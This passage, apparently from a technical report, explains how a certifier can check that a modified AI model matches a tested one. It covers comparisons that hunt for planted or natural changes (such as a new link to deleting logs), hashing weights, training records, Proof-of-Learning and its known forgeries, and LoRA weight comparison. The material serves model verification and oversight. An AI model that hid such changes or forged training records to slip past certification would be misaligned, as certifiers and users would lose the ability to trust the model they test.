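For now, internal evidence is better at finding differences than at ruling them out. If a comparison reveals a new association with deleting logs, the certifier knows what to test next. If it reveals nothing, the certifier needs to know how often the same method finds planted changes of a similar kind and size. Natural changes may be harder to find than planted ones, so that rate could overstate how often the method finds them.

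### What training records can establish

Training records add evidence of where the modified model came from. The developer can record a cryptographic hash of each file of weights and data, a short code that changes if the file changes. If the hash of the model in use matches that of the model the certifier tested, the weights are the same. If the software and settings are also the same, each state can be paired with itself, so the two models are bisimilar. This is the easiest check in the certificate, and it prevents the mistake of certifying one version and releasing another.

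A useful record covers three things:

- The starting weights show whether the modified model really descends from the reference model, and whether it shares a base model with a teacher that nobody has reviewed.
- The data, including which model wrote them, show which cues to try and which safeguards the training might have weakened.
- The steps, meaning the code, settings, random seed and order of the examples, allow somebody else to repeat the training.

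Repeating a long training run is expensive, and rounding differences between machines can prevent an exact match. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a cheaper check in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The developer saves the weights at intervals, and a verifier repeats the training between a few of those saves to see whether the results are close enough to the saved weights. Other researchers have since found ways to forge such records, partly because the verifier has to tolerate small differences. The check is therefore stronger evidence against an honest mistake by the developer than against deliberate deception.

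Even a perfect record doesn't show how the model behaves, as emergent misalignment and subliminal learning demonstrate. But it does let a certifier train control models like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues. If the developer made the change with a LoRA adapter, the certifier can also compare the two sets of weights to confirm that nothing outside the adapter has changed.
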